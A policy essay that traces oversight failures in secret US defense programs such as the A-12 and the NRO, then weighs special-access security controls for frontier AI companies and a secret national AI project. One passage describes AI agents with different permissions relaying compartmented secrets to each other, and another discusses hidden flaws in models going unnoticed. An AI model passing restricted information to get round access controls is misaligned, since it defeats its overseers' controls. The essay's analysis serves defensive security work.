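Christle's office normally checked cost data on all large defense contracts. Wayne Abba, who worked there, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that the A-12 program's classification kept the office out. On March 26, 1990, officials gave one of Abba's colleagues access. The colleague reported that the contract was a disaster, and Christle confirmed it almost immediately.

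Secrecy weakened Christle's warning even after he was allowed to give it. He was new to the program only because its managers had kept his office out of it for two years. Betti told investigators that he saw Christle as "a new kid on the block," and so trusted the Navy and the companies instead.

Security rules got in the way of other checks too. In January 1990 a team of Pentagon cost analysts visited the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth and had to leave their notes with the company for a security review. One set disappeared, and the company then decided that it had contained nothing classified. According to Aviation Week (1990), the program office also skipped a routine performance report to Navy headquarters because the software for preparing it was on a computer in a building without clearance. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that officials passed on information orally when they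 would normally have written it down.

In an ordinary program, Christle's office would probably have raised the alarm in 1989, well before Cheney reassured Congress. But the first two warnings came from people who had access, and their superiors dismissed them. Abba was a friend of Christle and later the government's expert witness against the companies, so he had reasons to stress how well the office did. Still, his account agrees with the official inquiries on the main point, that the data were good and managers ignored them.

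Managers of open programs have done the same. Abba mentions the C-5 transport, whose overrun became public in the 1960s after Ernest Fitzgerald, a Pentagon cost analyst, disclosed it to Congress using the same type of data. The C-17 transport is an even closer comparison. It was not a special access program, but McDonnell Douglas was building it under a fixed-price contract, and Cheney's review cleared it too. It also went far over its ceiling, and in 1993 Les Aspin, by then Defense Secretary, disciplined several Air Force officials over their handling of it. GAO found in a broad 2005 assessment that weapons programs were costing more and taking longer to develop.

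When managers ignore a warning, an analyst on an open program can take it to any member of Congress or a reporter, as Fitzgerald did, though he lost his job for it. An analyst in a special access program could lose his clearance or face prosecution for doing the same thing.

Financial reporting was one check that worked, because it was outside the compartment. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas had agreed to split losses roughly equally, but in mid-1990 General Dynamics told its shareholders that it would lose $450 million, while McDonnell Douglas reported no loss. The mismatch helped lead Aspin, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, to ask the inspector general to investigate.

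### The cancellation and the money

As of December 1990, the companies estimated that it would cost $5.4 billion to finish developing the aircraft, and the Navy estimated $7.5 billion. The Pentagon's independent cost analysts calculated a range of $9.5 billion to $17.4 billion, depending on when the aircraft first flew and how much work remained at that point. The analysts' figures included the government's own costs, which the companies' estimate did not. "No one can tell me exactly how much more it will cost," Cheney said.

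On January 5, 1991, the Secretary of the Navy argued for rescuing the A-12 Avenger II program, but Cheney refused to ask Congress for the money. Two days later the Navy terminated the contract for default, blaming the companies. No A-12 ever flew. The government had spent almost $2.7 billion on the contract, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991).

The inspector general later corrected its report's statement that Cheney had decided to terminate the contract. He had decided only against a rescue, and the Navy had terminated the contract. The distinction mattered because the companies argued in court that the Navy's contracting officer had not made the decision independently.

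### Two decades in court

The companies sued in 1991. If they had defaulted, they would have to return $1.35 billion the Navy had paid for work it never accepted. If the government had canceled for its own convenience, it would owe them money, and a trial court at one point awarded them $1.2 billion. After further trials, the judge changed his mind and ruled for the government.

In the companies' main defense, General Dynamics argued that it fell behind because the government had failed to share what it knew about stealth (Chesney 2011, *State Secrets and Today's Supreme Court Decision in General Dynamics Corp*). The claim was plausible because other companies had built the F-117 and the B-2 in separate compartments. But a court could test it only by examining what the government knew, and the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure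 would harm national security.

The state secrets privilege goes back to *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows had sued over the crash of an Air Force bomber, and the Supreme Court let the government withhold the accident report without any judge reading it. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and said little about secret equipment. The case shows the danger of accepting such a claim without reading the document, but not how often the government misuses the privilege.

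The lower courts had refused to hear the companies' defense because of the secrets, but still ruled for the government. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this result in *General Dynamics Corporation v. United States* (2011). It held that if secrets prevent a court from trying a plausible defense, the court can't decide who breached the contract and must leave both sides where they were on the day they filed suit. The companies therefore kept the $1.35 billion, and the government did not have to pay the $1.2 billion. The justices compared the case to *Totten v. United States* (1876), which bars lawsuits over secret contracts for spying, and reasoned that both sides must have accepted this risk when they signed.

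Under this rule, the outcome depends on how much the government has already paid. Suppose the government cancels a secret contract after a company has spent $100 million and received $80 million. If the company has a plausible defense that a court can't hear, it loses $20 million even if the government was at fault. If it had received $110 million, it would keep the extra $10 million even if it had failed completely. Companies doing secret work therefore have good reason to demand early payment or a higher price.

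The case returned to the lower courts, and the companies settled in January 2014 for about $400 million in goods and credits. Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, supplied three electronic warfare jets, and General Dynamics gave the Navy credit toward a destroyer. No court decided whether the government's secrecy about stealth helped cause the failure.

### Timber Wind and TSSAM

Timber Wind was a project to develop a nuclear-powered rocket, run by the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon's missile defense agency. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit Report on the TIMBER WIND Special Access Program* (1992) questioned whether it should have been a special access program, so the possible failure here was the secrecy itself rather than an overrun.

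The inspector general could have examined the decision at any time, but began the audit only after someone outside the Defense Department raised concerns. By then the press had revealed the project. If officials had announced it at the start, nuclear engineers and people worried about launching a reactor could have objected years earlier.

Other reviews were more favorable. Also in December 1992, GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) reported that the Defense Department had properly established its special access acquisition programs and that inspectors and auditors were paying more attention to them. In 1999 the department's auditors investigated a hotline complaint about special access rules on two Air Force programs, Big Safari and Senior Year, and made no adverse findings in their draft. Timber Wind is therefore evidence that officials sometimes misused special access, but not that they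 usually did.

The Tri-Service Standoff Attack Missile (TSSAM), a stealthy cruise missile for the Air Force, Army and Navy, had serious cost problems. The Pentagon began it in secret in 1986 and disclosed it in 1991. GAO's *Missile Development* (1993) warned that major subsystems still had technical problems, that the cost of each missile had risen, and that production should not start as planned. Several flight tests failed, and in December 1994 the Defense Secretary announced that he would cancel the missile. By then it was a $13.7 billion program, according to GAO's *Missile Development* (1995). That total covered the planned purchase of the missiles, so it was much more than the government had spent.

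GAO published its warning 14 months before the cancellation, so secrecy can't explain the final delay. Secrecy might explain some of the five years before 1991, when outside engineers and most of Congress could not question the design. Reducing the services' order also raised the price of each missile, as it would have in an open program.

Another missile, Tacit Rainbow, suggests that ending special access doesn't quickly end a failing program. The Air Force designed it to circle over a battlefield and attack enemy radars. It was a special access program from 1980 until March 1986, when the Pentagon removed those controls, but the Pentagon took about five more years to cancel it.

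### The satellite agency's money

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and runs American spy satellites. The government kept its existence secret until 1992. Unlike the cost analysts in Christle's office, the NRO's main overseers already had access. The Pentagon, the CIA and the congressional intelligence committees were supposed to review its budget.

In August 1994 the Senate Intelligence Committee, which does most of its work in secret, held an unusual public hearing on a new NRO headquarters in Virginia that cost more than $300 million (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *NRO Headquarters Project*, hearing record, 1995). Senators said the agency had never clearly told them the full cost. An ordinary agency would have had to request the building in a published budget, where any member of Congress, reporter or local official could have seen it and asked about it.

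A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Agency Reportedly Salted Away $1-Billion Fund* (1995) reported that the NRO had accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent money without telling Congress or its supervisors at the Pentagon and the CIA. The agency had apparently broken no law. Satellites take years to build, so Congress provides some of the money before contractors need it, and the NRO had kept collecting more than it spent.

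The estimate then grew to $3.8 billion, according to Aviation Week's *Depletion of NRO's budget may have gone too far, Kaminski says*. In January 1996 the Pentagon took $820 million of the NRO's money to pay for operations in Bosnia, and the Senate Intelligence Committee asked why the balance was larger than it had expected, according to Aviation Week's *Senate panel sees NRO forward funding larger than expected*. Congress also ordered the CIA's inspector general to review the accounts. In April, Clinton sent Congress a report on steps to reduce the balances and improve the agency's financial management (*Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on the Intelligence Community Budget*, 1996).

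Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, thought the overseers' cuts might have gone too far. But $3.8 billion is a lot for three sets of overseers to miss. Access lists alone can't explain the failure, since all three could ask for the accounts. They depended on a few staff to notice what thousands of people could have seen in an open agency's accounts. Open agencies also build up large unspent balances, especially for ships and aircraft, but outsiders can usually find them in published budget documents.

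### The workers at Area 51

Former workers at Area 51 alleged that the government had burned hazardous waste there in open trenches in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They reported breathing problems, cancers and skin rashes, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. In 1994 workers and their families sued the Air Force, and sued the Environmental Protection Agency for allegedly failing to enforce hazardous waste law.

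That law provided the check on the base by requiring inspections and letting citizens sue if the government fails to carry them out. The workers had been inside the base and had seen the smoke, but they could not get the records showing what was in it. Their doctors, state regulators and the public had no access to the base.

In February 1995 Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall invoked the state secrets privilege, and in 1996 a federal judge in Las Vegas ruled for the Air Force. The ruling, reprinted by the Environmental Law Reporter (1996), refers to the site only as "the operating location near Groom Lake". The judge dismissed the other case because the EPA had inspected the site after the workers sued and President Clinton had exempted the base from disclosing the results. In November 1998 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

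The versions of the exemption published in the Federal Register (1999) and by the White House (2002) free the Air Force from waste rules only where those rules would require it to disclose classified information about the site to unauthorized people. Each version lasted one year, so presidents had to keep renewing the exemption. The base still had to handle its waste lawfully, but only people with the right access could check that it did.

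The lawsuit probably led the EPA to inspect the base sooner, but the workers never learned what they had breathed. Many unclassified bases burned the same waste. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, for instance, worked beside open burn pits. Veterans could campaign publicly and bring medical evidence to Congress, which expanded their benefits in 2022. The Area 51 workers could not do the same because they could not even establish in court what the fires contained.

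Either the Air Force used secrecy to avoid responsibility for harming the workers, or the workers were wrong and it could not clear itself in public. A judge with the right access could perhaps have appointed doctors with security clearances to examine the records and tell each worker about the health risks without revealing where the chemicals came from.

### More recent cases

The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks contractors' bills, has a special unit for classified contracts. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2017) recommended that the agency create a formal process for requesting access to programs, review the unit's leadership and assess every year whether it had enough staff. Auditors had complained in the 1980s about delays in getting access, and more than 25 years after the A-12 Avenger II they apparently still had no standard way to ask for it. The report does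 not show that any particular program overran as a result.

A recent dispute at the Department of Homeland Security shows how an access list can block a check, though it did not involve a weapon. The department's inspector general found a security problem at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, and wrote a classified report on it. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department limited the findings to 13 people, including three members of Congress and two of the inspector general's staff. No TSA leader was on the list, and for more than five months the auditors could not formally discuss the problem with the agency that had to fix it.

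Overseers can also lose access for reasons other than classification. Congress created a civilian office to oversee how special operations forces buy equipment. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, reports that GAO found this office could not get into the meetings or see the program data it needed. The command it was supposed to oversee had not been required to keep its cost information up to date.

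## Applying these controls to a frontier AI developer

Most special access program (SAP) controls are designed for programs with a government customer, American staff and a product that few people will ever touch. Frontier AI companies hire from around the world and sell their models to the public. They could adopt some SAP controls quickly, but others would make them lose much of their speed or staff, and a few would not work at all.

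### What a spy would want

An AI developer's most valuable secrets are its model weights, its training methods and its research plans. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The methods include how the company prepares data, designs a model and keeps a long training run stable. The plans cover what the company will try next, which ideas have failed and which deals it is negotiating.

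Stolen weights would help a rival more than a captured aircraft would. Engineers who recovered pieces of an F-117 still had to work out how to manufacture one, whereas anyone with enough chips can run a copied model. The file can take up terabytes, but someone with unthrottled access can copy it easily, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). A training method may fit on a few pages or in someone's memory, and a spy may be able to learn a developer's plans just by listening in meetings.

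### Security levels and where the companies stand

In 2024, RAND, a research organization, published a scale for rating how well a developer protects its model weights. Each level corresponds to the most capable attacker that the developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
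| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

An SL5 attacker might have more than 1,000 staff and several years. According to AI Frontiers, it could hack the network, recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery and study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions, all at once. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's scale, told the magazine that a national AI project would need SL5 only if it had to withstand a rival like China that was pursuing its own project.

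In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic "at or just below" SL3. Daily Sabah attributes the rating to two unnamed people and adds that Reuters could not verify it. The exact level is therefore uncertain, but the evidence that both companies fall short of SL4 is better. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said on the record that neither had fully reached SL3. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Anthropic acknowledged in August that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state hackers. Anthropic also said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the level required.

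The companies' models are becoming more attractive to steal. That same week, U.S. officials said that discoveries at leading AI companies threatened some widely used encryption, though they did not consider the danger immediate.

### What the companies already do

AI companies already use some SAP practices. Constantin (2026), citing a *Financial Times* article, reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans to watch for threats among its own staff. It says it vets employees strictly, and told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs.

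These measures resemble special access program controls, but the company sets and enforces all of them itself. No government official approves each person's need to know, and no outside inspector can stop the work if a safeguard fails.

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper about two days earlier. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. He was not authorized to enter the room, where executives often discussed unreleased research and dealings with the government, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

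Prosecutors also allege that he had searched a workplace tool for executives' locations and meetings, and that security staff found a similar recorder in his bag on October 5. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that nobody has proved the allegations in court or publicly established a link to a foreign government.

SAP facilities use device bans, bag searches and escorts to prevent this kind of spying. Footage allegedly shows the engineer going back into the room on October 5, five days after the discovery, though OpenAI may have left the room open to see who returned. Locking such rooms and hiding executives' calendars from people who don't need them would be cheap.

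The recorder would not have captured any weights, so the RAND scale is of little use for assessing protection against this kind of theft. Someone could still use a television to steal the plans of a company that had reached SL4 for its weights.

Employees can also copy files in ordinary ways. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer with uploading hundreds of confidential files, including material on the company's supercomputing data centers, to a personal cloud account. ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* reports that prosecutors also alleged a colleague scanned his badge to make him appear to be at work while he was in China. A turnstile records only the badge, so identifying the person holding it would require a guard or a camera.

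### Facilities

Isolated data centers could protect model weights much as secure facilities protect weapons designs. AI Frontiers describes buildings with armed guards, no personal devices, and servers with no outside connection. An AI developer would also have to check its hardware for tampering. A SAP accrediting official can inspect walls and alarms, but can't easily tell whether someone altered a chip at the factory.

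*When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2025) describes an investigation by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyze a data center. Gladstone also warned that Chinese parts could give Beijing access to data centers. SAP facility rules concentrate on eavesdropping and theft, so a developer would need extra protection against sabotage.

Nobody could hide a large data center. A 300-megawatt data center uses as much electricity as roughly 250,000 American homes. It needs high-voltage lines and a substation, and its cooling equipment releases nearly all that energy outdoors as heat, which infrared satellites can detect. The CIA could hide the U-2 beside a nuclear test site in Nevada because the aircraft needed only a runway and some hangars.

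A developer could still hide what it does inside a data center, because a building that trains a secret model looks much like one that answers customers' questions, though patterns in its power use might reveal the difference to a capable spy agency. A secret AI project would resemble an acknowledged SAP such as the B-21 bomber.

The government has begun planning for such sites. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, gave officials 90 days to draw up a computing roadmap that should include high-security facilities for advanced AI. These facilities would serve national security agencies, so a private company might not be able to train its next commercial model there.

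### Networks

Cutting researchers off from the internet would probably slow them more than moving them into a guarded building. They rely on outside software that changes constantly, on data from the web and on new papers. An isolated project can copy these things in, but someone must check each copy for hidden malicious code.

Suppose a project uses 500 outside software packages, each with one update a month, and a reviewer works 160 hours a month. At one hour per update, three or four reviewers could keep up. A serious search for a deliberate back door might take 20 hours per update, which would require 63 reviewers. The project could reduce the work by updating less often, but it would miss improvements and fixes for known security flaws.

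Isolation would also complicate ordinary experiments. An engineer could not start a test from home or rent extra cloud computers for a week. Weapons designers accept similar limits, but their competitors usually work under the same rules, while an AI developer that adopted these limits alone would compete against companies that had not.

### Staff

SAP candidates must be U.S. citizens. AI Frontiers cites a count in which nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, but it classifies them by where they earned their undergraduate degrees. Some have since become Americans, and others have never worked in the United States. The share of non-citizens at the leading companies does not seem to be public. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the government approved 219 H-1B visa beneficiaries for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026.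 That number excludes permanent residents and people on other visas, and some of the 219 may have left.

In June 2026 the US government briefly applied a nationality rule to a frontier AI developer. An export control directive that Anthropic received on June 12 barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from accessing two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government was apparently worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, a flaw the company considered minor.

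Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply with the US order, according to NDTV's *What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. Managers gave staff several different explanations, and nearly a week later many still did not know the reason.

The directive lasted 18 days. In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted companies and institutions, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and the company began restoring wider access the next day.

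Before the directive, officials had floated a ban on foreign nationals working on such models but never put it into a draft of that month's executive order on AI, according to a source cited in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026). The final settlement covered only two models, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out, so the government could still impose similar limits on future ones.

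Many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals, and *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) argued that applying the rule to every company could make frontier development unprofitable or even illegal. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers would go home, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Eighteen days is too short to test either prediction, but the episode does show that companies had no ready way to separate users or staff by nationality.

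SAP rules would exclude more people than export controls usually do, because export law generally treats permanent residents like citizens and SAPs do not. The benefit of excluding them is uncertain. William Bell, Thomas Cavanagh, Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes were all Americans with clearances, so a citizenship rule would have stopped none of them.

Homeland Security News Wire favors a published framework for vetting foreign staff according to the risk their access poses. The White House memorandum, signed a week before the directive, offers willing companies help with vetting, which could be combined with such a framework. But checking someone's past is harder in a country whose officials won't cooperate, so vetting would probably be least reliable for the people the government worries about most.

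Researchers who dislike the questionnaire or the polygraph can also refuse them and join a startup. AI Frontiers quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought top engineers would do this if told to live in rural North Dakota.

### How many of 3,000 staff could get clearances in a year?

Suppose an AI developer with 3,000 employees asks the government to clear as many as possible for Top Secret work. Assume that:

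- 60 percent are U.S. citizens, and 5 percent of those already have the right clearance;
- 80 percent of the other citizens agree to apply;
- the company can prepare 50 applications a week;
- each takes 243 days, the recent average for contractors;
- the government approves 90 percent.

Only applications submitted in the first 122 days, or about 17 weeks, would finish within the year. The company could submit 850 in that time, and 765 would succeed. With the 90 people who already had clearances, 855 people, or 28 percent of the staff, would be cleared. If all 1,368 willing applicants could apply on the first day, the total would be 1,321, or 44 percent.

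| Share of staff who are citizens | Cleared within a year | Cleared eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 825 | 881 |
| 60% | 855 | 1,321 |
| 80% | 885 | 1,762 |

Citizenship makes little difference in the first year, when the application queue limits the number of cleared employees, but it matters a great deal later. If government help cut the wait to 148 days, the government-wide figure for early 2026, a company with 60 percent citizens could reach 1,321 cleared employees within the year.

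These estimates probably overstate how much work the company could do in the meantime, because they cover only clearances, and each person would still need approval for a particular special access program.

Clearing everyone may be unnecessary. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the full weights of its best model, so SL5 restrictions would affect only small groups. If 300 people needed that access, 855 cleared staff would be more than enough. But if 40 percent of the 300 were not citizens, the company would have to replace or reassign 120 of the people who knew the work best.

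### Compartments

A model's weights are well suited to a compartment because a small team can control the files while other researchers send questions to the model without being able to copy it. The developer could also require two authorized people to approve any transfer of the weights, as the National Security Agency began doing for sensitive tasks after Edward Snowden's leaks.

Training methods are much harder to divide. An aircraft team can build an engine to an agreed size and thrust without knowing how the radar works. A training run is one long computation, and when a model learns badly, the cause could be the data, the code, the settings or a faulty chip. Whoever investigates needs to see all four. In the earlier example of ten compartments, raising the number of integrators from 20 to 200 more than doubled the average amount one insider could expose. An AI project might need the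 higher number.

People who leave also take their knowledge of methods with them, as Noshir Gowadia did with exhaust nozzles. If 10 percent of the 3,000 staff left each year, 300 people a year would take what they remembered to other employers. Someone who remembers which training ideas failed could save a rival months of experiments.

The threat of prison that deters cleared staff from revealing secrets might not apply to a frontier AI developer's staff. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. They normally couldn't classify a company's own training method unless the government paid for the work or took control of it. Trade secret law would still protect the method, but with looser rules about whom the company may tell.

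### AI agents

The SAP access process doesn't fit AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as writing and testing code with little supervision. The process relies partly on interviews with neighbors, enforceable agreements, and the fear of losing a career, none of which apply to an agent.

Companies would have to control AI agents through computer permissions. The compartment's access approval authority could decide what each agent may read, and that access could expire at the end of each task. Agents have one advantage over people here, since the company can record everything an agent opens and delete its working notes afterwards, but can't erase what an engineer remembers.

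The danger comes from AI agents with different permissions working together. An engineer outside a compartment might ask her agent for help, and it might ask another agent that can read the compartment's files. If the second agent answers, she learns the secret without approval. Ordinary need-to-know has the same weakness.

A model can also learn secrets in training. If a company trains its internal coding assistant on all its code and messages, the assistant may be able to reveal parts of every compartment to anyone who questions it. Like an integrator, it would have knowledge from across the compartments, but thousands of people could consult it. The company could train a separate assistant for each compartment, which would be expensive, or train one on harmless material and let it open a compartment's files only for people approved for that compartment.

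Export controls raise a related problem. After the June directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies that they might have to control internal tools and autonomous agents that send information to a restricted model. A company would first need to find and list them all, and the list would be hard to keep current if agents can call other software.

### Customers

A weapons program can choose when an enemy first encounters its weapon, but a commercial AI company needs millions of people to use its product every day, and each of them can study its answers. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that nobody could extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training a smaller model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

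Limiting outgoing traffic would help prevent direct copying of the model weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, and a data center sends out 100 million answers a day of 5 kilobytes each, or 500 gigabytes in total. If a thief could hide only an extra 1 percent in that traffic, copying the weights would take 400 days, by which time the model might be out of date. A research site without customers would send out much less, so copying them from there would take even longer. The limit wouldn't stop distillation or someone carrying out a hard drive.

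A developer could therefore keep its newest model on isolated computers and sell older ones. It would lose revenue by delaying each release, and customers could study each model once it went on sale. Secrecy would protect only what separates the internal model from the public one, which is much less than the company's whole technology.

### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

Most public estimates of how much these controls would slow a developer are qualitative. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that stronger protection would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and fewer staff with access. Gupta reports that these steps could slow model development but gives no percentage. Building isolated data centers could plausibly delay a company's most advanced training by months or even years, unless it kept using its existing sites in the meantime.

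Whether controls preserve a company's lead depends heavily on how much they slow its research. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a foreign rival, and new controls slow its research by 10 percent. After two years, it has lost 2.4 months of its lead. Without the controls, a theft of its weights and methods could eliminate the whole lead. If the controls stopped every theft, they would preserve more of the lead on average only if the chance of a theft without them were above 40 percent over those two years (2.4 ÷ 6). The threshold is 20 percent for a 5 percent slowdown and 80 percent for a 20 percent slowdown.

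This calculation counts only the lead. A rival could also use a stolen model for hacking, which would justify controls at a lower probability of theft. But real controls would stop only some thefts, which would raise the probability needed to justify them.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to raise security at AI companies. It rates government-enforced standards as the most effective, including against state hackers, and the most burdensome for the industry. Voluntary cooperation would burden companies least but protect only some of them. A mandatory standard would slow American competitors together, so none would lose ground to the others by complying.

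| Control | Does it transfer? | Main reason or price |
|---|---|---|
| Access lists and two-person approval for weights | Yes | Most staff don't need to copy the weights |
| Secure meeting rooms, bag searches and device bans | Yes | Cheap, and would hinder hidden recorders |
| Monitoring of insiders | Yes | Companies already do some of it |
| Government clearances | At a price | About 28 percent of staff in the first year of the example |
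| Isolated data centers | At a price | New buildings, checked hardware and delay |
| Isolated research networks | At a price | Slower access to outside software and data |
| Compartments for training methods | At a price | Many researchers need to see the whole run |
| Computer permissions for AI agents | At a price | Separate assistants, and limits on how agents share information |
| Citizens-only staffing | At a very high price | Many key researchers may be foreign nationals |
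| Personnel vetting for AI agents | No | Agents have no past to investigate and can't sign agreements |
| Hiding the site | No | Power lines and heat give it away |
| Isolating a model on public sale | No | Customers must be able to reach it |
| Keeping methods from leaving with staff | No | People remember what they learned |

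## Arguments for and against a secret national AI project

An AI developer can set up access lists and locked meeting rooms by itself. It needs the government for clearances, for warnings about foreign spies and for the criminal penalties that protect classified information. People who want the government more involved often call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, but that phrase can mean at least three arrangements:

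- a government-run project, in which officials direct the most advanced AI development at secret sites, as the Army did with the atomic bomb at Los Alamos;
- secured private labs, in which companies keep ownership but work under government security rules, as Lockheed did at the Skunk Works;
- selective classification, in which companies work as they do now and the government keeps only certain tests or results secret, as it did with wartime patents.

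### The case for a national project

Supporters usually have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI significantly more capable than people at every task. Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early case in *Situational Awareness*, an essay he published in June 2024. OpenAI had recently fired him, allegedly for leaking, though he had also written an internal memo criticizing its security. He argued that AI had improved steadily as companies used more computing power and would soon speed up AI research, so superintelligence could well arrive before 2030. He expected accidents or alarming demonstrations to make national security officials take AI seriously and consider locking down the companies or nationalizing their research.

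That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at any intellectual task. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI and data center companies. Its recommendation was about money and speed and did not call for secrecy.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) proposed a much more secretive approach. They work at Gladstone AI, the consultancy that warned about cheap attacks on data centers, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They argued that the United States has no real lead over China while China can steal its companies' work. They said China may even know more than the U.S. government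 about OpenAI's latest advances, because American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies. Their recommendations included new data centers with security built in from the start and operations to disrupt rival countries' projects. They also recommended starting work on the secure sites before anyone decides on a full national project, because parts of the infrastructure take years to build.

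Their argument depends on three premises: superintelligence is close, it would give its owner a lasting military advantage, and the companies cannot protect it themselves. The third premise has the best support. In 2026, security assessments reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the level needed to stop criminal gangs. Harris and Harris went further and said that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous insiders, and employees worried about security are more likely to talk to people investigating it.

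AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives an economic reason why companies might not secure their AI adequately. The strictest security would be too expensive for any one company, and a company that slowed down to build it could lose to a less careful competitor. Some of the work, such as repairing software that everyone uses, would also help rivals who paid nothing. The article proposes that the government help companies rather than run a national project. It could share intelligence about attackers, have its experts stage mock attacks and perhaps grant security clearances to key staff.

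### Could a secret project catch its own mistakes?

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, responds to the case for secrecy. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful AI system reliably do what its developers intend, and that many experts need to examine the problem, so secrecy would leave too few people able to notice that something was wrong. The argument also applies to a company that hides its best model.

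Supporters of secrecy can reply that outside critics are not much help unless they can study the model, and that giving them access gives spies more people to recruit. Which side is right depends on how much these critics can find without access.

Suppose a model has a hidden flaw, and everyone looking for it works independently. If 20 insiders with full access each have a 10 percent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent (1 − 0.9^20). If 1,000 outsiders who see only published reports each have a 0.2 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86 percent (1 − 0.998^1000). The chance that both groups miss it is less than 2 percent.

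But the insiders would not really be independent. People who trained a model together tend to share assumptions, so their true chance could be far below 88 percent. A secret project could give outside critics security clearances, though managers would decide whom to admit and when. The Navy's A-12 Avenger II program kept out Gary Christle's cost analysts for two years, and officials then discounted his warning because he was new.

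Some company scientists want outside scrutiny too. Daily Sabah reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in December 2026 for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems.

### Whether a race defeats its own aim

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), accept the supporters' premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race. If China's leaders also expect that advantage, an American project close to success would look like an urgent threat, and they might sabotage or attack it. A race would also leave less time to make sure the system stays under control. And if the United States won, the few people in charge could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

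They conclude that each country would be better off if both held back, and that a country would race only because it didn't trust the other. Suppose each government scores the outcomes as 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. If it puts the probability that the other will hold back at q, holding back averages 4q and racing averages 1 + 2q, so holding back is better when q is above 50 percent. If racing alone scored 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the other did.

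Secrecy makes it harder for either government to be confident that the other is holding back. Each would need a way to check, such as inspecting large data centers, and a secret project would be designed to resist such checks.

Harris and Harris think a race has already begun. They point to Chinese infrastructure spending, which they estimate at about $250 billion after adjusting for prices, and think China's labs could compete even without spying. If they are right, q is low and American restraint would let China get ahead. But data centers also have ordinary commercial uses, so the spending is weak evidence of a secret national effort. Harris and Harris agree with Katzke and Futerman about sabotage. They expect China to try it and recommend that the United States do the same.

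### Who would control the result

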